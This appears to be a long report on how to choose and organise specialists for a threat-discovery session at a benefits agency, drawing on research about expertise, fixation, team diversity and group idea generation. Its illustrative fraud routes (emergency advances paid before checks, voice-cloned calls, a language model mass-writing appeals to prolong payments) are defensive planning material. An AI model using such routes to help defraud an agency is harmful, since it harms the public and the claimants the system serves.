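The tasks in these studies differ from threat discovery more than the participants differ from the specialists. Crilly and Cardoso (2017), in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, point out that most fixation studies concern physical products, open-ended problems and the early stage when designers generate ideas. Threat discovery is an early stage too, and they mention fixation-like effects in the design of software and services, which are closer to a benefits system than physical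 products are. They also note that people can fixate on one interpretation of the problem. If the organisers ask how a claimant could use AI to defraud the agency, the specialists may never consider fraud by a landlord or a member of staff, however varied their examples are.

The size of the effect is uncertain. A claims assessor has far more relevant knowledge than a student asked to improve a university, so a few examples should narrow her search less. But long experience can also make people fixate on familiar answers, even when they see no examples.

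## How expertise blocks unfamiliar answers and what outsiders add

The Einstellung effect occurs when a familiar method comes to mind first and keeps people from seeing a better one.

Luchins demonstrated this in 1942 with the jar puzzles described earlier. His participants first solved five puzzles with the formula B − A − 2C, then met two that also had a shortcut. For example, with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, the formula works, but so does 23 − 3. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that more than 80% of participants missed the shortcut. On the next puzzle, which only the short method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of a group that had not practised the formula.

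Crooks and McNeil gave people between 0 and 40 practice jar puzzles and found that flexibility fell steadily as the number rose. Those puzzles teach only one method, whereas an expert knows many, so the result doesn't show that the most experienced specialists would be the worst people to invite. *Einstellung defused* reports that people who handled real jars at a sink relied less on the practiced rule than people who worked on paper.

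### Chess players and the familiar checkmate

Chess is useful for studying expertise because every serious player has a rating. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet showed players a position and asked for the shortest way to win. The position could be won by the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that every good player learns early, or by a less familiar sequence of three moves.

Players who missed the shorter win then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that the smothered mate was impossible but the three-move win still worked. Weaker players saw only this second version.

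| Level of player | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the short win when the familiar one also worked | Found the short win when it was the only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Master | 5.5 | 100% | not tested |
| International Master | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
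| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

Every expert could find the short win, but most missed it when the familiar one was available. International Masters did about as well with the familiar win available as Class A players did without it, and the levels below them showed the same gap. Bilalić and colleagues concluded that the familiar answer lowered experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill. Players that much weaker would normally have almost no chance of beating them. Each level had only six to eleven players, so the percentages for each level are rough. A second experiment with four other positions and twelve players at each expert level produced a similar gap.

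The effect weakened as skill increased and disappeared for the Grand Masters in this position. Bilalić and colleagues also gave the first version to several players below Candidate Master level, and none of them found the short win. The chess results therefore suggest looking for better experts, and they give no reason to replace experts with less skilled people.

Players who missed the shorter win searched about as long as those who found it. All of them noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter, typically for seven to ten seconds. They had unlimited time and chose when to stop, so the experiment can't show whether ten more minutes would have helped. Other experts underestimated how hard the shorter win was to find. Twelve strong players who saw both answers predicted that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find it, but only 18% and 0% did.

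Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded the eye movements of expert chess players. Players who had found one solution said they were looking for a better one, but they kept looking at the squares involved in the first. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, explain this as a loop in which the first idea directs attention to information that fits it, and that information makes the idea seem right. The players were unaware of this.

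Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* describes a similar 2013 study by Heather Sheridan and Eyal Reingold, with 17 novices and 17 experts. Players who settled on a helpful familiar move rarely looked at the squares that would have revealed the better one. When the familiar move was an obvious blunder, all the experts and most of the novices found the alternative. People seem to have more trouble looking past an answer that works fairly well than one that fails.

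In the benefits session, a forged tenancy agreement is a fairly good answer. The document examiner may list it and keep thinking about paperwork while believing he has moved on. The organisers could imitate the moved bishop by closing the familiar route and asking, "Suppose the agency detects every forged document. How would you defraud it now?" The chess studies did not test an instruction like this, and it may work less well than changing the board. Even after the bishop had moved, experts who had seen the first version needed 78 seconds to find the short win, compared with 37 seconds for similar players who had not seen it.

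### Knowledge that misleads

Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, tested whether knowing a subject can hurt people on a creative task. She used word puzzles in which people look for one word that forms a phrase with each of three others. For "plate", "broken" and "shot", the answer is "glass". People who know baseball tend to think of "home", which fits "plate" and "broken" but not "shot". On ten puzzles with misleading baseball answers like this, people who knew little about baseball solved about four on average, and people who knew a lot solved about two.

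Wiley's later work found few ways to help people who knew a lot about baseball get past that knowledge. *When two heads are better than one expert* (Wiley and Jolly, 2003) reports that warning people not to use their baseball knowledge did not help. A break alone helped only people who knew little about baseball, but those who knew a lot did benefit from hints about the solution given during the break. Pairing them with novices also had some success, which the next section discusses.

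Bilalić and colleagues object that Wiley's participants were experts in baseball, not word puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about experts working in their own field. But specialists in a threat discovery session are also working slightly outside their field. The claims assessors are experts in processing claims, and the organisers ask them to think like someone who wants to cheat. Wiley's result may therefore apply better to them than to chess masters playing chess.

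Wiley also describes a 1991 study by Marchant and colleagues that is closer to the agency's work. People read about a tax law that disallowed some standard business deductions, and expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply it correctly. A benefits lawyer could keep reasoning from last year's rules in the same way. The organisers can reduce this risk by listing recent changes to the agency's process before the session.

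In 2010 the management researcher Erik Dane called this problem cognitive entrenchment, which he defined as a high level of stability in what a person knows about a field and how that knowledge fits together. He argued that entrenched experts are more likely to fixate on familiar solutions, adapt less well to new conditions and produce fewer radical ideas. He did not think that expertise always leads to entrenchment, and he proposed that experts can guard against it by working in a field that keeps changing and by regularly giving attention to matters outside it. On this account, an assessor who has worked through several changes of rules, or has moved between agencies, would be a better choice than one who has spent as long in one unchanging office.

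Dane's article is a theoretical argument, and some of the evidence behind it has weakened. In 1995 Hecht and Proffitt reported that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at drawing the surface of the water in a tilted glass. A 1997 study found the opposite. Tenney, Rochford and colleagues (2026), in *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task*, note that many articles, including Dane's, cite the first result without mentioning the second. They repeated the test in Germany with 407 people, including Oktoberfest servers. The experienced group's lines were off by 9.2 degrees on average and the other group's by 9.5, which was not a statistically significant difference. The chess experiments do not depend on the water-level findings, but the replication is a reason to doubt any general rule that experience makes people worse at their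 own work.

### Scientists who solved problems outside their field

If specialists overlook unfamiliar answers, people from other fields might supply them. Jeppesen and Lakhani tested this in 2010 using InnoCentive, a company that posts corporate laboratories' research problems online and offers prizes for solutions. They studied 166 problems involving more than 12,000 scientists. The companies judged the entries without knowing who had sent them.

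Jeppesen and Lakhani asked solvers to rate how far the problem was from their own field on a seven-point scale, from inside their expertise, through its boundary, to outside it. Solvers were more likely to win the further the problem was from their field. Women also did better than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani attributed to women's position at the margins of the scientific establishment.

A scientist from a distant field was more likely to win than one from a nearby field, but was still very likely to lose. With 12,000 scientists and 166 problems, a typical participant would have had about a 1 in 72 chance of winning even if every problem had found one winner. An organiser who invites one outsider is therefore unlikely to get the result that a company gets by advertising to thousands.

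Franke, Poetz and Schreier (2014) tested a more specific kind of outsider, people from analogous markets, who face a similar problem in a different setting. They asked carpenters, roofers and inline skaters how to improve carpenters' respirator masks, roofers' safety belts and skaters' kneepads, all of which people avoid wearing because they are uncomfortable. Ideas from the analogous groups were more novel but less ready for immediate use. Differences in general ability between the groups could not explain this result, because each group could be insiders for one product and outsiders for another.

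For the benefits agency, the analogous specialists might be an insurer's fraud investigator and someone who handles false refund claims at an online shop. Both know how people exploit a system that has to pay quickly and check afterwards. Their ideas may need more work before they fit the agency, as the carpenters' and skaters' ideas did.

*Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity* (Psychological Science, 2016) gives a more cautious account of this literature. It accepts that insiders are more prone to inflexibility, but notes that both insiders and outsiders can produce creative ideas and that the precise role of knowledge distance remains unclear.

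### Why the contests may not transfer

InnoCentive's solvers chose which problems to attempt, so the outsiders in the data were mostly people who thought they had something to offer. A chemist with no idea how to solve a biology problem could skip it. The organisers of a threat discovery session choose the outsiders themselves and usually cannot tell in advance which of them will have a relevant idea.

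The companies had also already turned each difficulty into a precise question. Often their own scientists had tried their usual methods on it and failed, which favours outsiders. In a threat discovery session, nobody has tried the obvious answers first, and finding the question is much of the work. An outsider can start straight away on "find a way to receive money before the agency checks the documents", but must learn how the agency works before answering "list ways to defraud us".

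An objective test matters just as much. A chemist can run a proposed reaction to see whether it works, so a company can collect many poor entries and keep the one that succeeds. The agency can test some fraud routes on a copy of its system, but it can't test a route that depends on how a tired helpline worker would react to a crying caller. A specialist has to spend time judging each outsider's idea that can't be tested.

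Most of InnoCentive's outsiders were trained scientists with deep knowledge of another field. Neither they nor the carpenters resemble a person chosen for knowing nothing. The results support inviting experts from other fields but provide little evidence about generalists.

Organisers can't always recruit by open advertisement either. To let thousands of strangers attack the emergency-advance procedure, the agency would have to publish how it works.

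### Students and security experts on the same case

*An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* (Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues, 2019) is the closest comparison with threat discovery. A bow-tie diagram shows the threats that could cause one unwanted event on the left, its consequences on the right, and the barriers against each. In this study, the unwanted event was cheating in a supervised digital exam that students took on their own laptops.

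About 30 graduate students, mostly in teams of two or three, spent half an hour on the task and handed in 13 diagrams. Three security experts worked separately for about an hour each. The experts' diagrams had 6 threats on average and the students' had 3.8, but the two groups' combined lists were almost the same length. The same experts also analysed an online shop selling digital goods, and Meland and colleagues compared the experts' work with 31 models that earlier students had drawn, mostly in pairs.

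| What the participants listed | Different entries from students | Different entries from experts | Entries on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to cheat in the exam | 14 | 12 | 7 |
| Ways to misuse the shop | 48 | 18 | 17 |
| Vulnerable parts of the shop | 7 | 16 | 1 |
| Security measures for the shop | 19 | 24 | 5 |

Meland and colleagues conclude that the students, taken together, performed similarly to the experts on a familiar and well-defined case. For the exam, the two groups were more alike in how many threats they found than in which ones. The students found 14 threats and the experts found 12, with 7 in common, so the students found 58% of the experts' threats. The experts concentrated on technical threats, while the students included more traditional cheating, such as notes hidden in a sweet wrapper.

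The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many threats both groups missed. If the students found 7 of every 12 threats that exist, their 14 threats imply a total of 14 × 12 ÷ 7 = 24. The two lists together contain 19, so both groups missed about 5. The true total is probably higher, because both groups would have tended to name the easy threats.

This was not a fair test of expertise, because Meland and colleagues did not assign people to groups at random and the students outnumbered the experts by about ten to one. The students had also taken several digital exams, while the experts had little experience of taking them. The two groups therefore had different kinds of expertise, and Meland and colleagues recommend combining security experts with the people who use a system.

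For the online shop, the students listed 17 of the experts' 18 kinds of misuse, such as fake reviews, stolen passwords and malicious code in the goods. They found only 1 of the 16 vulnerable activities, the ordinary functions that make the shop exploitable. Part of this gap may be because the students paid little attention to vulnerable activities, which 24 of their 31 models left out entirely, and because the experts knew the notation better. But knowing which function a thief could exploit takes experience of building such systems, whereas anyone who has shopped online can imagine what a thief might want to do.

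### Proposing a route and judging that it works

A harm route whose steps only a specialist knows has the same two parts. An outsider is very unlikely to write "apply for an emergency advance, because the agency pays it before checking the paperwork", but an outsider from insurance could write "look for any payment that goes out before the checks". Although that entry is too vague to test, a claims assessor who reads it may think of the emergency advance at once.

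Suppose an assessor has a 50% chance of listing the route on her own, and six outsiders each have a 20% chance of writing the vague version. The chance that at least one of them writes it is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. If the assessor then has a 90% chance of making the connection, the session's chance of finding the route rises from 50% to 83%. If she has only a 30% chance of making it, the session's chance rises to 61%. These figures are invented, and they assume that the assessor's own ideas and her response to the outsiders' ideas are independent. In this example, what outsiders add depends heavily on the person who reads their entries.

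The Einstellung effect can also impair the assessor's judgement. In the third experiment in *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić and colleagues recruited twelve chess players who specialised in one line of play. In the first position, a well-known plan was the best choice. In the second, a bishop on a different square made the plan bad, as all the players knew. The third kept the bishop there but changed other details, including a knight's square, so that the plan worked again. Four of the five Grand Masters found it, and all seven of the other players missed it. Most players had mentioned the plan and rejected it.

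AI could change a fraud route in a similar way. The former helpline manager may have been right for years that nobody could impersonate hundreds of claimants by telephone, because it would take hundreds of convincing callers. Voice cloning removes that obstacle without any change to the helpline's procedure. If an outsider proposes the route, the manager may recognise the procedure and reject the idea for a reason that no longer holds.

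The organisers can therefore collect the outsiders' entries without asking anyone to approve them, then ask a specialist to add the missing steps. A specialist who thinks a route would fail should name the check that stops it, and a machine learning engineer can say whether that check would still stop someone using current AI tools. This takes a few minutes for each rejected entry and leaves a written reason for the separate team that later ranks the list. That team also distrusts unusual ideas, as a later section discusses.

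## When mixed knowledge in a group adds ideas

In the earlier calculation, specialists replaced half of the generalists. Group members differed only in knowledge, and the list included every idea the specialists thought of. Members of real groups differ in other ways too, and they often keep useful knowledge to themselves.

### Three kinds of difference

Functional or job-related diversity means that group members have different jobs and professional knowledge. Cognitive diversity means that they think differently. For example, one investigator might start from the money and work backwards while another reads the procedure step by step. Demographic diversity covers traits such as age, gender and ethnicity.

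These kinds overlap. Someone who has lived on disability benefits may know how long the agency takes to answer a letter, even if a personnel form records only the disability. Researchers also define the kinds differently. *Team-Level Predictors of Innovation at Work* (Hülsheger, Anderson and Salgado, 2009) counts education as job-relevant, while *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) counts it as cognitive.

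Wallrich and colleagues describe reasons to expect mixed teams to do both better and worse. People with different backgrounds bring more knowledge and share fewer blind spots, but people also tend to favour those who resemble them, which can cause conflict and poor communication. The researchers expect the benefit to come most directly from cognitive differences and the conflict mainly from demographic ones.

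### How small the average effects are

Several meta-analyses of workplace teams report correlations between diversity and performance, which are negative when more diverse teams tend to do worse. *Defying conventional wisdom* (van Dijk, van Engen and van Knippenberg, 2012) covered 146 studies. Wallrich and colleagues covered 615 reports, and the detailed figures for their study come from its preprint, *Diversity and Team Performance*.

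The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that a team with above-median diversity also scores above the median on the outcome, assuming both follow bell curves. With no relationship, the chance is 50%.

| Meta-analysis | Kind of diversity | Outcome | Correlation | Chance of an above-median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hülsheger and colleagues | Job-relevant | Innovation | 0.155 | 55% |
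| Hülsheger and colleagues | Job-relevant, team-level studies only | Innovation | 0.24 | 58% |
| Hülsheger and colleagues | Age, gender, ethnicity and similar traits | Innovation | −0.133 (not significant) | 46% |
| Van Dijk and colleagues | Job-related | Performance | 0.05 | 52% |
| Van Dijk and colleagues | Demographic | Performance | −0.02 (not significant) | 49% |
| Wallrich and colleagues | Job-related | Performance | 0.042 | 51% |
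| Wallrich and colleagues | Cognitive | Performance | 0.020 | 51% |
| Wallrich and colleagues | Demographic | Performance | 0.014 | 50% |
| Wallrich and colleagues | All kinds | Creativity and innovation | 0.056 | 52% |

The largest figure, 0.24, comes from only ten studies with 598 teams. Hülsheger and colleagues also adjusted their correlations upwards for measurement error. Bell and colleagues combined 92 studies in 2011 and found positive correlations for differences in functional background and negative ones for differences in gender and ethnicity, none stronger than about 0.1.

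Results vary widely around the averages. *Diversity and Team Performance* estimates that the correlation in 80% of settings should lie between −0.17 and 0.22, so settings where mixed teams do worse are common. Functional and cognitive differences helped more when the work was complex, and diversity helped more in research and development teams. Van Dijk and colleagues likewise found that job-related diversity was more closely related to innovation than to routine performance. Bell's team found the strongest benefits in product design teams. Threat discovery resembles these favourable cases, but even in those cases the average correlations in the 2024 study were below 0.1.

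It is unclear whether friction between members explains the small averages. *Building blocks of idea generation and implementation in teams* (Byron, Keem and colleagues, 2022) found few studies that examined what happens inside teams.

These results transfer poorly to a threat discovery session for two other reasons. First, they concern people who have to work together, often for years. In the 2024 meta-analysis, 48% of the studies were of management teams. Second, the outcomes studied include putting ideas into practice, which the twelve specialists don't have to do.

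Second, the studies measure how different people are but not whether their knowledge is relevant. The most common measure, the Blau index, is the chance that two random picks from the team have different jobs, when the same person can be picked twice. The twelve specialists score 0.86. If two pastry cooks replaced the claims assessors, the group would still score 0.86, but probably nobody would list the emergency-advance route.

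### Gender mix in an electronic brainstorm

Experiments on idea generation avoid the first problem, since strangers work together for a few minutes and only have to list ideas. In *Revisiting the Effects of Gender Diversity in Small Groups on Divergent Thinking*, Peter, Michinov and colleagues randomly assigned 2,261 business students to groups of three or four. The groups typed ideas for ten minutes on either a neutral topic or one associated with gender. The researchers compared five gender mixes, from all men to all women.

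Peter and colleagues found that all-women groups produced more ideas than every other kind of group except those with two men and two women. The all-women groups also covered more categories and had more original ideas, but only compared with groups that had a single woman. Peter and colleagues report no advantage for any mixed group. They suggest that being the only woman or man makes gender more noticeable and can split a group.

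This gives organisers no reason to expect that balancing men and women will in itself produce more ideas, but there are other reasons to do it, including fairness and the different experiences people bring. If being the odd one out does hold people back, the same might happen to a helpline manager among eleven engineers, though this experiment covered only gender. Having people write separately should reduce the problem, since nobody has to address the group.

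### Hong and Page's argument for diverse problem solvers

A more ambitious claim is that a diverse group can beat a group of the best individuals. Hong and Page (2004) supported this claim with a simulation and a theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. By diversity they meant differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains that these need not follow differences in race, gender or age.

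The simulation arranges 2,000 points in a circle and gives each a value. A "solver" searches for the highest value using an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, so there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible solvers. For example, a solver with steps 3, 8 and 15 that starts at point 100 first checks point 103 and moves there if it has a higher value. From its current point, it then tries 8 steps ahead, then 15, then 3 again, and stops when all three steps fail in a row.

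Hong and Page scored each solver by the average value it reached from all starting points. In a group, the solvers took turns, each starting where the previous one had stopped. Ten solvers picked at random did better together than the ten with the highest individual scores.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson reproduced this result in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, and the lists of solvers she published there help explain it. The ten best solvers use only ten different step lengths, and three of those solvers use the same lengths, 6, 10 and 17, in different orders. Her ten random solvers use 19 of the 20 possible lengths. A group gets stuck only at a point higher than every point its steps can reach, so the random group has 19 steps to try before it is stuck, and the best group has 10.

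The theorem makes a similar claim in general terms. It rests on four main assumptions:

- Every solver sometimes stops before reaching the best answer.
- From any answer except the best one, at least one solver in the pool can find an improvement.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.
- A second copy of a solver adds nothing to the first.

Thompson illustrates the proof with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Group A contains the solvers picked by fifty throws. There is a 99.9% chance that all six appear at least once, and if they do, the second assumption guarantees that the group finds the best answer. Group B contains the best fifty solvers from 10,000 throws. The best solver will come up well over a thousand times in those throws, so Group B consists of fifty copies of it. By the fourth assumption, fifty copies do no better than one, which sometimes fails, so Group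 A does better than Group B.

Thompson concludes that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. It also has no implications for hiring, because an employer cannot choose fifty copies of one applicant. She also found an error in the original statement, which needs the further assumption that no two answers have the same value. The simulation generally does not meet the theorem's assumptions.

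Thompson also disputes that diversity explains the simulation's results. Hong and Page scored the difference between two solvers by comparing their lists position by position. When Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity scores, they did worse than the median random group, so she credits randomness instead.

That objection is weaker than the others because Hong and Page's measure of diversity is poor. By that measure, the solvers (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) are as different as two solvers can be, yet they get stuck at exactly the same points. The measure could therefore fail to predict success even if having many different step lengths helps.

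Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated and analysed the models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*. They concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

### What the theorem means for choosing participants

The theorem does not justify choosing the twelve specialists at random or replacing experts with less capable people. Its second assumption requires a pool that can make progress from every point. If nobody in the pool knows about emergency advances, a group drawn from it at random won't find that route. The theorem also assumes that solvers can tell immediately whether a new point is better, whereas participants in a threat discovery session often cannot tell whether a route would work. Finally, the solvers are looking for one best answer, while the session needs to find many different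 routes.

The simulation does support the narrower point that organisers should judge each candidate by what they would add to the people already chosen, which the coverage formula also implies. Suppose one candidate would list 30 routes, 27 of which the others would also list, and another would list 12, 4 of which the others would also list. The first candidate adds 3 routes and the second adds 8. Organisers can't know these numbers, but they can ask what a candidate has worked on that nobody else in the group has.

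### Why knowledge in the room goes unspoken

A group with the right people in it may still not hear what they know. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of groups chose the strongest candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided that candidate's good points among the members. These groups could have recovered all the information by talking, but fewer than a quarter chose the strongest candidate.

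Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. For example, suppose option A has eight advantages and option B has five. All four members know B's five advantages, but each knows a different two of A's. Every member sees five reasons for B and two for A, so B looks better until the members combine what they know.

In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the information everyone had than of the unique information only one member had, a gap of about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that mentioned a larger share of the unique information made better decisions. Communicating by computer instead of face to face made no difference to how much unique information groups shared.

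Part of the explanation is simple probability. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. If n people know it, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.7ⁿ:

| People who know the fact | Chance that somebody mentions it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 12 | 99% |

This is the formula for a session's chance of finding a route, with mentioning in place of listing. A group is therefore more likely to mention what everybody knows than what only some members know, even when nobody is withholding information.

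People's opinions add to the problem, because people tend to bring up facts that favour the option they already prefer and discount facts that don't. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) argue in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* that groups have to discuss and process information thoroughly and without bias to do better than their members could alone.

This second cause should matter less in threat discovery, because the specialists are making a list and have no favourite option to defend. The first cause still applies. A claims assessor may also say nothing about emergency advances because she assumes everybody knows how they work, and the others cannot ask about a procedure they have never heard of.

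### Announcing expertise and writing first

One remedy is to tell the group who knows what. In 1995 Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum gave groups of three students a murder mystery in which each member had extra clues about one suspect. Groups discussed more of these clues when the researchers announced which member knew most about which suspect. Telling members privately about their own expertise was not enough.

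In the benefits session, the organiser could introduce the assessors as the people who know what the agency pays before it checks. But this works only for expertise the organiser already knows about. To find other expertise, the organiser can ask all twelve participants before the session what they know about the agency's process that the others probably don't. Announcing roles might also lead the others to stop thinking about parts of the process that seem to belong to someone else.

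Having people write first deals with the problem more directly, because the assessor doesn't have to wait for a gap in the conversation to mention a fact. It works best if people write down facts and routes but not which threat they consider most serious. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt reported in 2010 that people who learned one another's preferences before a discussion paid less attention to the information discussed and made worse decisions. The ranking team can collect opinions about seriousness later.

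Writing first also lets the group benefit from most of its differences in knowledge without any conversation. The document examiner's list and the payments analyst's list can go into the same pool even if the two never meet. Any friction that mixed teams suffer in the workplace studies has little chance to arise between people who work in separate rooms.

### Routes that join two fields

Pooling individual lists can miss an attack when no single person knows enough to describe it. Suppose a benefits lawyer knows that claimants who appeal keep receiving payments until an official decides the case. A machine learning engineer knows that a language model can write thousands of appeals, each different enough to need a separate reading. Together they could describe a fraud in which the appeals delay every decision for months while the payments continue. Working alone, the lawyer may miss it because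 she thinks of appeals as slow to write, and the engineer may miss it because he doesn't know about the interim payments.

Page's *Making the Difference* draws a related distinction between two ways a group can benefit from varied tools. The first is simply having them, as an investor benefits from a varied portfolio. The second is "superadditivity", when a combination of tools achieves more than the tools do separately. Page attributes the advantage of diverse groups in problem solving to superadditivity. Both benefits matter in threat discovery, because identifying the emergency advance takes only one person's knowledge and identifying the appeals fraud takes two people's.

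Suppose the lawyer and the engineer each have a 5% chance of thinking of the whole appeals route alone. Separate lists would then include it about 10% of the time. Now suppose they also talk, and each has a 60% chance of mentioning the relevant fact. If both facts come up, there is a 50% chance that one of them sees the connection. The chance of finding the route rises to 26%. If the organiser asks each of them to explain what the other is unlikely to know, and this raises the 60% to 90%, the chance rises to 46%. These figures are invented and assume the steps are independent, but the example illustrates how a conversation between two specialists can fail for the same reason as a hidden profile, because a fact that only one of them knows may never be mentioned.

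These conversations can happen in pairs. With six pairs talking at once, twelve people can all meet one another in eleven rounds. At five minutes a round, that takes 55 minutes of the three-hour session. The experiments that Diehl and Stroebe listed also suggest that pairs lose less by taking turns than larger groups do. The organisers could save time by skipping pairs from the same field, though two people with the same job title may still know different things.

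Pairs will miss routes that need three specialisms, and twelve people form 220 groups of three, too many to try. A written exchange can reach some of these routes. After the first round of private writing, each specialist writes a few facts on cards, such as "Payments continue during an appeal" or "A model can hold hundreds of conversations at once". Everyone then reads the cards and writes new routes alone. Because the cards contain facts rather than finished routes, they give readers less to copy, although they could still narrow what people think about. Readers may also not understand every card, whereas in a five-minute conversation the engineer can ask the lawyer what an interim payment is.

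## Why people hold back ideas that may be judged or dangerous

Pairs and cards help a specialist contribute what she knows only if she is willing to share it. The claims assessor might think of the emergency advance in the first minute and still leave it off the list, because it makes her office look careless or because she doesn't know who will read it. Psychologists have directly tested one such reason, evaluation apprehension, which is the fear of being judged. Threat discovery gives people other reasons, including the fear that an idea will do harm if it spreads outside the session.

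### Judges behind a mirror

In 1980 Maginn and Harris told people working alone that three judges behind a one-way mirror were rating their ideas for quality and originality. They produced about as many ideas as people who were not watched. Diehl and Stroebe suspected that the topics, such as having extra thumbs and saving petrol, were too harmless to embarrass anyone. Their own work used the topic of foreign workers in Germany. Some possible answers, such as paying the workers to go home, counted as right-wing, and students could not say them among their friends.

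They tested this suspicion on 36 male psychology students, who worked alone on two topics for 15 minutes each. Half suggested ways to improve television entertainment and life in the suburbs. The other half suggested ways to reduce the number of foreign workers and increase economic growth, aims that most students there opposed. Some students heard that judges behind a mirror would rate their ideas, others heard that psychology classes would watch a video of them, and the rest heard nothing about evaluation.

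| Average ideas per student and topic | No evaluation mentioned | Video for psychology classes | Judges behind a mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial topics | 53.9 | 32.4 | 26.6 |
| Controversial topics | 39.2 | 19.3 | 24.8 |

Expecting evaluation cut output by about 45% on both controversial and uncontroversial topics. Diehl and Stroebe had predicted that output would drop only on controversial topics and that fellow students would inhibit people more than unknown judges would. The differences they predicted were not significant, but each combination of topic and evaluation had only six students, too few to detect anything but a large effect. Students who expected evaluation did not report feeling less at ease than the others, so specialists who tell the organisers they felt comfortable may still have censored themselves.

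Osten (1992), in *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking on the Performance of Brainstorming*, found no such drop in the same experiment that supported blocking. He told some groups that he would observe and videotape them. These students felt more closely evaluated than the others, but they listed about as many uses for a brick and consequences of an extra thumb. Osten suggests that the evaluation was too mild, that American and German students may differ, or that his topics had too little social relevance. The last explanation is doubtful, since Diehl and Stroebe's students produced fewer ideas even about television. The first seems more likely, because the students Osten watched rated how much their own performance was being evaluated at only about 4.5 on a seven-point scale.

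An employer who reads the specialists' list is probably a stronger threat than a psychologist filming the session. Osten's students also felt more evaluated by people outside their group than by its members. Organisers who worry only about the mood in the room may therefore overlook the readers whose judgment matters most to the participants.

### Judging the group instead of the person

Diehl and Stroebe's third experiment combined the mirror and the video and added talking groups. Sixty-four students, half of them women, worked on the topic of foreign workers, alone or in groups of four. Like the high school boys, some expected an individual assessment and others a pooled one.

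| Average ideas per four people | No evaluation mentioned | Judges and video |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal groups, individual assessment | 102 | 66 |
| Nominal groups, pooled assessment | 82 | 78 |
| Talking groups, individual assessment | 52.5 | 40 |
| Talking groups, pooled assessment | 34.5 | 36 |

Students who expected to be assessed individually produced fewer ideas when they faced judges and a video. The drop was 36 ideas in the nominal groups, where people work alone and their ideas are pooled afterwards. When the assessment covered four people together, the judges and video made almost no difference. People seem to worry less about judgement when it falls on the group.

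Pooled assessment also invites free riding, though. Without the judges, nominal groups produced 20 fewer ideas under pooled assessment than under individual assessment. Diehl and Stroebe explain both results by what people think the assessor wants. Students who thought the number of ideas mattered produced more when the researchers could identify their work, but those who expected someone to judge quality censored themselves.

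The organisers of the benefits session could use both halves of this result by counting how many entries each specialist writes and hiding the writers' names from the people who judge the entries. The payments analyst would know that somebody will notice if she writes nothing, but anyone who rejected a weak entry of hers would not know she wrote it.

The evidence for this is thin. The experiment had sixteen groups spread over eight conditions, so each number in the table is the average of two groups. One student with 30 more ideas than a typical classmate could raise that average by 15, which is most of the gap between 82 and 102. The difference between the effects under individual and pooled assessment was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to estimate the size of that difference reliably.

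### Believing that the others know more

In 1969 Collaros and Anderson told each member of some groups that all the others had worked in brainstorming groups before. They told a second set of groups that one unnamed member had, and told a third set nothing about experience. The third set produced the most ideas, and the groups whose members believed all the others were experienced produced the fewest. People who had been told about experienced members also reported feeling more inhibited and more reluctant to offer ideas.

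Diehl and Stroebe suggest instead that people surrounded by experts think their own effort is dispensable. This would also explain why Maginn and Harris's judges had no effect, since a person working alone is never dispensable. But feeling dispensable wouldn't by itself make people feel inhibited, so the questionnaire answers slightly favour the original explanation. Both could have operated at once.

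Either explanation is a concern for a meeting of twelve specialists, whose organisers will introduce everyone as an expert. The finding also seems to conflict with the murder-mystery experiment, in which announcing each member's expertise helped. The likely reason is that the two studies involved different kinds of expertise. Someone experienced in brainstorming could be better at every part of the task, so the others had less to add. In the murder mystery, each expert knew most about one suspect, so the others could still contribute what they knew about the rest. Introducing the assessor as "our leading fraud expert" could therefore make the other eleven people keep quiet. Saying "she knows what the agency pays before it checks" tells the group where her knowledge is needed.

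Some people hold back more than others. Osten cites a 1981 experiment by Jablin in which less apprehensive people produced more ideas and were more satisfied with their group's work. Camacho and Paulus reported in 1995 that talking reduced output more in groups of socially anxious people than in groups of relaxed people. When they mixed the two, the relaxed members' output moved towards that of the anxious members. If everyone has to talk, a session with one nervous specialist might therefore lose some of the other members' ideas as well as hers.

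### What anonymity changes

In 1990, Connolly, Jessup and Valacich compared groups that typed their ideas into computers anonymously with groups that did so under their names. A person secretly working for the researchers posted supportive comments in some groups and critical ones in others. Anonymous groups with a critic produced the most original solutions and the most comments overall. Named groups with a supporter produced the fewest, but were the most satisfied and thought themselves the most effective. The average quality of the solutions did not differ.

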